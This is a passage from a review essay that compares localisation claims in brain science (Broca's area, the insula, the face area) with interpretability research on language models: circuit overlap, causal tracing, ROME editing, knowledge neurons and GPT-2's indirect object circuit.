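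The approach has worked better for grammar. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to 67 kinds of English grammatical construction in seven models and found that the units it identified supported the models' grammar.

### Comparing circuits

Hanna and colleagues compared whole circuits instead of units. They borrowed a distinction from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) between formal competence, which means getting the form of language right, and functional competence, which means using language to reason, recall facts and so on. They chose five tasks of each kind, such as subject-verb agreement and naming a country's capital, and found a circuit for each in five models. Each circuit had to have a faithfulness of at least 85%, where

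faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on the corrupted input) / (full model's score − score on the corrupted input)

For example, if the full model scores 4 and the corrupted input gives −4, a circuit that scores 2.8 has a faithfulness of 6.8 / 8, or 85%.

They measured overlap by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. If models had a single language network like the brain's, formal circuits should have overlapped far more with each other. However, differences in circuit size limit how high this measure can go. The agreement circuit contained 0.71% of a model's connections on average and the largest circuit 3.00%, so their overlap could not exceed about 0.24 even if the larger contained all of the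 smaller.

In a second comparison, Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks. Formal circuits did better on formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits did better on functional tasks. The circuits therefore look dissociated when judged by their performance across tasks, but not when judged by the connections they share. The two measures can disagree because circuits that share only a few connections might still perform each other's tasks if those connections are the most important.

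Kisako and colleagues asked whether such differences reflect the task or just the words in it. Five models did the same sums in digits and in words, and the circuits for the two formats were similar. When the models spelled out an expression such as 2 × 1 + 3 instead of calculating it, the circuit changed. Circuits for arithmetic and for grammar mostly could not do each other's tasks, even for a matched pair in which one task was about which part of a sum to calculate first and the other was about which words in a short sentence belong together.

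The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where the circuit for spelling out expressions could also do sums reasonably well when it contained the top 2.5% of connections. In Qwen3-8B, circuits trimmed to the smallest size that still worked were more clearly separate. A circuit that is larger than necessary can contain connections that belong to another task.

### Four domains in larger models

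The clearest double dissociations so far come from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). They used 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical inputs with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most, ablated them, and tested the model on all the other tasks.

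| Neurons ablated | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Averaged over all pairs of tasks, the loss was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. A difference in difficulty cannot explain this result, because each domain's neurons mattered most for that domain.

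The main ablation replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the other input of the pair. This swap could make neurons look more specific than they are, because it misses any neuron that matters equally for both inputs. Zero and mean ablation would reveal such a neuron, and Han and colleagues report similar results with both methods.

They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 as a kind of null model, because it cannot do the reasoning tasks. The three kinds of reasoning did not separate there, so vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain their separation in the larger models. But language did separate from everything else in GPT-2. Since this happens even in a model that cannot do the reasoning tasks, it is weaker evidence that language and reasoning use different machinery.

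Removing these language neurons hardly affected other domains, whereas models without AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units could not do any verbal task. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units by comparing sentences with non-words, which picks out anything involved in reading. The other team compared "the key" with "the keys", which leaves out a general reading mechanism because such a mechanism treats both alike.

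### How specific a circuit is

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested specificity with six tasks and five models. They defined the specificity gap as the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit minus the average it loses when they ablate another task's circuit. If a task lost 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 55 without another task's, the gap would be 5 points. They also measured consistency, the share of a single example's circuit that also appears in the circuits of at least half of the examples.

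| Parts of the circuit | Method of finding it | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

EAP-IG and RelP are two fast ways to estimate the effect of patching each part of a network. The circuits of heads and MLP layers found with either method were consistent but barely specific to their task. Ablating them usually did more harm than ablating random parts of the same number and type, so they passed the standard test of necessity, but they passed it because they mattered for nearly every task. Mean ablation and zero ablation led to the same conclusions.

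In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Each of those layers contains thousands of neurons, so ablating one resembles removing a large region of a brain. The neuron circuits were task-specific, which agrees with Han and colleagues' result, but the neurons differed between examples. Only addition had larger components that were clearly specific to it. Ablating the components that appeared only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on other tasks.

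Other researchers had found that related tasks share components and concluded that the tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani found heavy sharing between unrelated tasks too, such as addition and school science questions. Shared components are therefore not enough to establish a shared algorithm unless someone shows that related tasks share more of them than unrelated tasks do.

Switching the method used to find a circuit changed the circuit more than switching the task did. On the overlap measure that Hanna and colleagues used, applied to components, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

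Lesions chosen for their effect on one task may also fail on a similar one. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes lesions that make a model's answers resemble the speech of people with aphasia, as judged by a classifier. The researchers found 18 of these lesions using one of two speaking tasks, but only one lesion reached its target on both tasks. Lesions for the same type of aphasia shared attention heads, but removing only the shared heads did not reach the target on either task.

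### Four tests of an attention head

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, combined ablation with three other tests to examine whether attention heads carry the operation that a prompt asks for, such as adding or subtracting clock times. Quirke tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

1. *Necessity.* Does ablating the head damage this kind of task more than other kinds?
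2. *Decodability.* Can a probe read the kind of task from the head's activation?
3. *Repair.* After the ablation, does restoring the head's own activation undo the damage?
4. *Transfer.* Does moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different operation make the model carry out the original one?

Quirke ablated five heads in a Qwen model, and the probability of the right answer to questions about clock times fell to about 15% of its former value. The effect on other kinds of question was much smaller. Restoring the most important of the five heads while the model read the prompt reversed 82% of the damage, and probes could identify the kind of task from the selected heads. By the usual standards, the restored head is a good candidate for one that signals which operation to perform.

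Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as likely. A control activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the increase was not evidence that the patch had transferred addition. The patch had changed the model's general state and made several answers more likely at once.

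Quirke's table of representative results lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests, and all eight failed the fourth.

| Model and task | Damage repaired | Effect of moving the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 82% | +1.209, but +1.338 for the control |
| Llama, properties of digits | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparing items | 95% | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 |

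A longer calculation gave the same result. In prompts of the form (a ± b) × c, a probe could easily tell whether Qwen had to add or subtract first. Adding the corresponding direction to the model's activations should have switched the operation, but the answer for the other operation appeared in none of 32 attempts. With no successes in 32, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends up to

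1 − 0.025^(1/32) ≈ 0.109

so a large effect is unlikely for that direction at that layer.

A transfer test can also fail because it is too weak to detect a real effect, and Quirke checked for this using cases where success was possible. In prompts that left the task open, inserting a known task direction raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small transformer trained to add and subtract, a similar intervention overrode the prompt in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random control. However, only one of three training runs produced a suitable direction. The larger models may therefore have failed the test because the rest of the prompt influenced the output more than one head did. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

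Moving an activation between prompts works for some heads, including the agreement head in pythia-1b. Grammatical number may be easier to move because it is a single piece of information with two values, while an operation such as subtraction has to change how the model uses everything else in the prompt.

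## Where a function or a fact is located

A localisation claim is a claim that a particular place carries out a function or stores a piece of information. Some such claims about the brain are more than 150 years old, and researchers have tested them with each new method. The claim that language models store facts in particular layers dates only from the early 2020s, but researchers have challenged it too.

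### Broca's area and speech

Louis Victor Leborgne lost his speech at the age of 30 and spent the next 21 years in a Paris hospital, where the only word he said was "tan". In 1861 he developed gangrene and came under the care of the surgeon Paul Broca. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* recounts that Broca had just come from a meeting where a colleague had argued that speech depends on the frontal lobes. Leborgne soon died, and Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe. A few months later, Broca found damage in much the same place in a second patient, Lelong. He concluded that the rear part of the inferior frontal gyrus, a fold low on the side of the frontal lobe, produces speech.

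Broca never cut open Leborgne's brain because he wanted to preserve it, so he saw only the damage on the surface. A CT scan in 1984 showed a large cavity deep inside, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Louis Victor Leborgne ou Monsieur Tan*. For *Paul Broca's historic cases* (2007), Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues scanned both patients' brains with high-resolution MRI and found that the damage in each went well beyond the surface and into the white matter, the fibres that connect regions. The area Broca had singled out also didn't quite match what is now called Broca's area.

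Doctors argued about the role of Broca's area in speech long before there were brain scanners. *An Atypical Presentation of Motor Aphasia* describes how Broca's former intern, Pierre Marie, denied that the area had any role. Jules Dejerine defended Broca, but thought that the insula and the underlying white matter were also involved.

Evidence from large samples of stroke patients has since supported the white matter explanation. In *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome*, Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2021) asked 134 people whose strokes had mostly damaged the left frontal lobe to describe a picture. As the same team summarised in a reply to critics (Lorca-Puls, Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues, 2021), how well people spoke in the long term was affected by damage to white matter near the front of the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres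 that links the frontal lobe to regions further back, but not by how much of Broca's area the stroke had destroyed. A stroke that destroys Broca's area can easily damage these fibres too, just as suction surgery on monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex cut fibres passing nearby.

This does not prove that healthy people speak without using Broca's area. The patients had had time to recover, and other regions may have taken over. Le Quotidien du Médecin notes that damage to Broca's area alone usually causes a mild, temporary aphasia, which would fit a region that normally contributes to speech but is replaceable. Or the region may do something less specific to language. *Mapping spoken language and cognitive deficits in post-stroke aphasia* links it to forming concepts and solving non-verbal problems, though in a small sample.

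Researchers in San Francisco reported in July 2025 that putting the sounds of a word in order depends on a wide network centred on the middle precentral gyrus, further back in the frontal lobe. Scientists had thought this area might only control the larynx, according to Neuroscience News. *Your brain sequences speech in a place scientists long overlooked* (Dolan, 2025) presents the study as upending a 150-year-old assumption, although the stroke studies had already undermined it.

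The claim about Broca's area therefore counts as "reinterpreted". Broca was right that damage to the left frontal lobe can abolish speech, but the lasting loss seems to come mainly from damage to the fibres beneath Broca's area.

### The insula and speech planning

People with apraxia of speech know what they want to say and can move their mouths, but have trouble coordinating the movements for a long or complicated word. In 1996 Nina Dronkers, who later led the scans of Broca's patients, compared 25 stroke patients who had this disorder with 19 who didn't. All 25 had damage to one small part of the left insula, a region of cortex folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, and none of the other 19 did. Researchers took this as evidence that this part of the insula plans speech movements.

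Blood supply is another possible explanation. Planning speech might depend on a frontal region near the insula and not on the insula itself. The middle cerebral artery supplies both regions, so a large stroke in its territory would damage both, while a small stroke elsewhere would damage neither. The insula would then be damaged in every patient with apraxia and in no patient without it. Distinguishing the two explanations requires patients with damage to only one of the regions.

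In *Re-examining the brain regions crucial for orchestrating speech articulation* (2004), Hillis, Work and colleagues chose patients by their lesions instead of their symptoms. They examined 80 people soon after their strokes, 40 with damage to the insula and 40 without. They also measured blood flow, because tissue that looks intact may get too little blood to work. Apraxia of speech was no more common in people with insula damage, but it was associated with damage or low blood flow in Broca's area.

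Dronkers found that every patient with apraxia had damage to the insula. To establish what the insula does, researchers need to know how likely apraxia is in patients who have insular damage but whose neighbouring regions are intact. Later researchers were correcting the confusion between these two probabilities, which also occurs in reverse inference.

Richardson, Fillmore and colleagues (2012) came to a similar conclusion in people whose strokes had happened long before the study. Damage to the inferior frontal cortex predicted problems with speech movements better than damage to the insula did. Because they compared two areas of cortex, their result can't rule out the white matter that Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues later implicated.

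Woolnough, Forseth and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the functional anatomy of the human insula during speech*, recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 27 patients. The rear of the insula became active only after people had started to speak, which is too late for planning. It was also active when they listened to speech or made other mouth movements. Before speech began there was very little activity, and most of that was in the neighbouring frontal cortex. The journal's reviewers warned that the absence of activity is hard to interpret, because electrodes sample only some of the tissue.

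The claim still has some support. *A case of pure apraxia of speech after left hemisphere stroke* (Pracar, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023, with Dronkers as a co-author) describes a man who had severe apraxia of speech without aphasia, which is rare. However, his stroke had damaged both the insula and the frontal lobe, so his case doesn't settle whether the insula was responsible. The overlap Dronkers found was real, but the path of an artery explains it at least as well as a speech-planning centre does, so this claim was also reinterpreted.

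### The fusiform face area

Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues reported in 1997 that an area on the underside of the temporal lobe responded more to faces than to objects in 12 of the 15 people they scanned. They located the area in each person with one set of scans and tested it with a separate set, which avoids the circular selection that inflated the correlations with personality. The area also responded more to faces than to scrambled faces, houses or hands, so it wasn't just responding to simple visual features or to body parts in general.

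Isabel Gauthier and colleagues suspected that the area has more to do with expertise than with faces. Nearly everyone is an expert at telling faces apart, and few people have as much practice with anything else. In 1999 they trained people to recognise invented creatures called greebles, and the area began to respond more strongly to them. In 2000 they found stronger responses to birds in birdwatchers and to cars in car enthusiasts. But the area still responded most to faces, so expertise may change its activity without being its function.

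James Haxby and colleagues raised a different objection in 2001. They could tell whether people were viewing faces, houses, cats, shoes or other things from patterns of activity across a much larger stretch of cortex, even when they left out the voxels that responded most strongly to the categories being compared. The pattern in the face area also contained some information about objects. This refuted the idea that information about faces is found only in the face area, but it does not show that the brain uses all of that information to recognise faces.

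Electrical stimulation gave the first direct evidence of what the face area contributes to perception. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a weak current through electrodes on the area in a man being treated for epilepsy. The man, who was looking at a doctor, said, "You just turned into somebody else." Objects in the room seemed to change far less, and sham stimulation had no effect. A later patient saw parts of faces on a box and a ball during stimulation. Recordings in macaques also support a role in face perception, since nearly all the visually responsive cells in one of their face areas responded more strongly to faces than to other things.

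Stimulation studies involve few patients, and current can spread to neighbouring tissue or along fibres. But results from three methods with different weaknesses support the claim that this area is selectively involved in seeing faces, and the claim has held up. Researchers still disagree about what the area computes and whether it does anything else.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a language model stores a fact such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle". They looked for the place by activation patching, in a version they call causal tracing. It has three runs:

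1. *Clean.* The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. *Corrupted.* They add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
3. *Restored.* They repeat the corrupted run but put back the clean activation at one word and one layer. If "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information the model needed.

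*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% in the clean run and 0.1% in the corrupted one. If restoring an activation raised the second probability to 46.2%, that activation's effect would be half the maximum.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. They had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, but not this early. Restoring only the MLP layers' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

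They also restored an early activation while holding the later MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring the activation then had almost no effect, so its usual effect depended on processing in the middle MLP layers.

They hypothesised that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention later carries this information to the end of the prompt. Tracing alone could not confirm that these layers store facts, because it measures activations, while a model stores what it has learned in its weights.

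### The ROME edit

To test the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues changed the weights of a single MLP layer and checked whether one fact changed with them. They treated the layer's second weight matrix W as a memory that takes in a key k, which identifies the subject, and returns a value v = Wk, which holds facts about it. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), replaces one value. To move the Space Needle to Paris:

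1. *Find the key.* They run the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the activations inside the MLP layer at the last token. The average is k.
2. *Find the new value.* They search for a vector v that makes the model predict "Paris" when the layer outputs it. A second condition keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" as they were, so that it remains a tower.
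3. *Change the weights.* They replace W with

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C records how keys vary in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. For any other key q, the output changes by v − Wk times the factor kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k. If C is the identity matrix and k is (1, 0), a subject with the key (0, 1) does not change at all, while one with the key (0.6, 0.8) moves 60% of the way. Similar subjects are thus the ones most at risk.

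Meng and colleagues built a collection of 21,919 false facts for such tests, called CounterFact. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Also when the prompt is reworded | Still right about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit to make the model describe Pierre Curie as a doctor, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still described Robert Millikan as a physicist. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

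### Tracing does not predict where to edit

The two sets of results matched only on average. Hase and colleagues checked 652 individual facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already produced correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside the layers that editing methods normally change, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. If a fact is easiest to edit where it is stored, facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there than facts with a weak one.

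Edits to a layer were not more successful when tracing had shown a larger effect there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for the edited fact raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But they got similar results with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, leaving much of it unexplained, and tracing explained at most another 3.2%. That maximum came from the task designed to be as much like tracing as possible,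 in which the model was forced to give the right answer despite a noisy subject.

Much of the tracing evidence still holds. In GPT models, the early and middle MLP layers contribute to recall at the last token of the subject, and that token is on average the best one to edit. But the assumption that a successful edit confirms where a fact is stored turned out to be wrong. According to Hase and colleagues, tracing is used to find where a model carries information while it processes a prompt, which is a different question from where to intervene to change the answer. Vilas and colleagues suggest that Meng and colleagues may have misidentified what the MLP layers do, because they did not specify each step by which the model arrives at its answer.

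### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) had already made the more precise proposal that about four of BERT's MLP neurons express any given fact. BERT has 12 layers, each with 3,072 of these neurons.

To find these neurons, the researchers raised each one gradually from zero to its normal activation and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They did this for several wordings of the same fact and kept those that scored highly on most of the wordings. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When the researchers rewrote the weights attached to the neurons, BERT gave the new answer in 34.4% of cases, compared with none for random neurons.

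Two details of the method make this less impressive. The researchers adjusted their threshold until it left between two and five neurons per fact on average, so the small number is partly their own choice. Also, if a neuron moves from zero to its normal value a with everything else fixed, adding up the changes gives

P(a) − P(0)

which is just the damage done by setting that neuron to zero. Choosing neurons by this score and then setting them to zero comes close to measuring the same thing twice. A better test was on new sentences from the web, where the neurons were much more active if the sentence mentioned both halves of the fact (0.485 on average) than if it mentioned only the subject (0.019).

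In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to grammar and found one BERT neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". Suppressing the plural neuron also made "several", "various" and "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often appears with plural ones, which suggests that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

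The small size of the effects is a bigger problem for the claim that neurons store facts than the discovery of grammar neurons, since a model could have both kinds. Suppressing the grammar neurons changed BERT's choice of word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. When Meng and colleagues tried the method earlier on GPT-2 XL, it raised the share of facts with the new answer on top only from 22.2% to 28.7%. The neurons therefore influence the answer, but most of what determines it lies elsewhere in the model. This claim is another reinterpreted one, because the observation stands but "storing a fact" was the wrong description.

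Niu and colleagues also tested ROME. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another edit made it send people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist. They concluded that ROME changes associations between particular words rather than knowledge. The Canada example is weaker support for this than the toothache example, because Meng and colleagues had already said that an edit works in only one direction, and ordinary training often has the same limitation. Models that learn "A is B" often can't answer when asked about B. *Case Studies* rates the evidence for both knowledge neurons and ROME as "causally suggestive", and comments that a tool can work for the wrong reasons.

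### Heads that choose between memory and context

A prompt can contradict what a model has learned. For example, if the prompt is "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", the model can copy "Rome" from the prompt or recall "Paris". Earlier researchers had found attention heads that make the model more likely to give the remembered fact. One possible interpretation was that these heads recognise and suppress false statements.

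Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, tried to reproduce and reconcile three such studies. The competing explanation was that these heads suppress copying in general, and so would favour "Paris" in this example only because the word available to copy is false. The two explanations make different predictions when that word is true, because only a head that suppresses copying should then make it less likely.

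Strengthening the heads could suppress correct facts, which supports general copy suppression. The heads' behaviour also depended on the subject matter, and more so in larger models. The heads' effect is real, but later work reinterpreted and narrowed the original claim.

### Factual recall in newer models

The evidence that facts are located in MLP layers came mostly from GPT models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares several model families by blocking parts of each model and measuring how much factual recall worsens.

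| Model | Where blocking did most damage |
|---|---|
| Most GPT models | Early MLP layers |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | Early MLP layers |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | Early attention layers |
| Most Qwen models | Early attention layers |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Both |

This narrows the claim about MLP layers to some models. Even the two LLaMA models differ, so a researcher can't assume that a result from one model holds for others in the same family.

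Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers a model needs to process the subject of a prompt, such as "Angela Merkel" in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They used 2,000 prompts for each of two models. First they froze the activations at the subject after a given layer and found the earliest layer that still let the model answer "German". On average this was around layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

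Then they removed layers from the middle. They fed each remaining layer the output of the one before it, and filled the gaps with activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it did not need the skipped layers. They continued until they had a short path of layers that was enough to produce the answer.

Nearly every fact needed several layers. Counting the embedding as a step, the average path had 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen. About 80% of facts in each model also had a second, longer path that ended much deeper, around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. In about a third of cases, the start of one path worked with the end of the other.

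Hochman and colleagues conclude that the view of facts as stored in specific MLP layers is "simplistic and misleading". Their evidence against a single storage layer is good, but two other conclusions need qualifying. Two thirds of the main paths in LLaMA skipped no layers, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen much better than LLaMA. And a layer may be necessary because it prepares or converts information that another layer stores, so a six-step path does not mean that the fact is spread over six places. They say they don't know whether the models ever use the second paths in normal operation. When they filled the gaps in a gentler way, LLaMA's second paths ended around layer 18 instead of 14, so the exact position of these paths depends on the method.

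*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) still uses the older view, describing MLP weights as directly encoding facts, though it presents this as a simplified picture. The claim that MLP layers contribute to recall has held in many models, but the claim that a particular fact is in a particular layer counts as "non-unique", because for most facts more than one set of layers can produce the answer.

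### Why an edit can work where the fact is not stored

A change in one layer can outweigh what other layers add to the residual stream. Suppose that layers 12, 13 and 14 each add 2 to the score for "Seattle", and nothing adds to the score for "Paris". Someone edits layer 5 so that it adds 9 to "Paris". The totals are now

Seattle: 2 + 2 + 2 = 6

Paris: 9

and the model answers "Paris", although the layers that supplied "Seattle" are exactly as they were. An observer who saw only the edit and the new answer might conclude that layer 5 had stored the location of the Space Needle.

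Hase and colleagues propose a possible explanation, that many layers could store a fact and some of them happen to. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact, and ROME's success at so many layers fits this. But Hase and colleagues see a difficulty with this explanation, because later layers depend on getting the right kind of input from earlier ones, so it should matter where new information enters. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works if it changes a step the model has to go through to get from the subject to the answer, whether or not the fact is stored there.

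ROME's second step is also likely to succeed almost anywhere, because it searches for whatever output produces the new answer. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed how misleading such a search can be, using truthfulness instead of single facts. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, and made its answers more truthful by adding a fixed direction to the output of those heads. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that the same kind of edit worked much worse at random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which by the usual standards is excellent evidence for the chosen heads.

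They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, the chosen heads and the random ones both did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. The first comparison had been unfair because its edits were calculated from the same activations that the probes had used to choose the heads. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited individually, 5 worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model, and the probes had rated none of those 5 highly.

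A successful edit is therefore evidence of location only if equally good attempts fail elsewhere. Stimulating the face area comes closer to passing this test than ROME does. Parvizi and colleagues applied a simple current, without searching for one that would produce a chosen illusion, and the patient saw the face change. ROME, by contrast, searches for a vector that produces "Paris".

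## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2, 2022 to 2026

Researchers have re-examined the indirect object circuit more than any other. It is part of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and it completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call it the most studied circuit in any language model. Some parts of the original claim about the circuit have held up better than others.

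### The task and the 26 heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, which were generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The logit difference, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1.

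They proposed that the model follows three steps:

1. Find the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that appears twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

To find the heads responsible, "Interpretability in the Wild" compared each prompt with one that had the same grammar but three different names, and so no right answer, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". It used a version of activation patching that it called path patching, which replaced one head's output with its value from the three-name prompt while holding every other head at its original output. The change could reach the prediction directly or through MLP layers, but not through another head. If the logit difference changed, the head had a direct effect.

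Five heads near the end of the model had a large effect on the logit difference. Three raised it and two lowered it. Wang and colleagues then worked backwards, looking for heads that influenced those they had already found, and ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads.

| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the probability of the name they attend to |
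| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Stop the name movers from attending to the subject, "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same thing by way of the word after the first "John" |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Pass information about "John" to that next word |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy names if the name movers are missing |

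"Interpretability in the Wild" separately tested several of the roles it assigned to attention heads. For example, it calculated what each name mover head would output if the head attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They also asked what the S-inhibition heads tell the name movers to avoid: the name "John", or the position where "John" first appeared. Patching in outputs from prompts with other names or swapped positions gave approximately

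logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and t is the same for the name, or 0 if the name is unrelated. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because other heads had started copying "Mary". The researchers kept the eight of these backup heads with the largest effects, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and only four closely resembled name movers. The abstract of a workshop version of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives the number of heads in the circuit as 28 instead of 26.

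### The original scores

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for faithfulness, one of their three criteria for a good circuit, by ablating every head outside it, replacing each head's output with an average over three-name prompts. The remaining circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, so faithfulness alone evidently could not show whether they had found everything.

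Completeness was meant to catch missing parts. If C is the circuit and M is the full model, then removing the same set of heads K from both should leave them with similar scores, so

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small, where F is the average logit difference. If K is the name movers, for example, a circuit that lacks the backup heads will fail while the full model copes. The differences were small when K was a random set or one of the seven groups. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst possible K, they found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

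Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter in at least some circumstances. For each head, "Interpretability in the Wild" looked for a set of other heads whose removal made it important. All 26 heads passed, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the logit difference.

The paper reported these gaps, including the failure on the hardest completeness test. It also left the MLP layers unexplained. Ablating every MLP layer after the first made the model unable to do the task, so the circuit describes what the attention heads do with those layers intact.

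### Why two heads lower the right answer

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads reduce the model's confidence in its predictions, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of these heads, 10.7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting both from zero), on ordinary web text.

Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its probability, which raises the probability of "war". The researchers call this copy suppression. In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so the head lowers its probability too, even though "Mary" is the correct answer.

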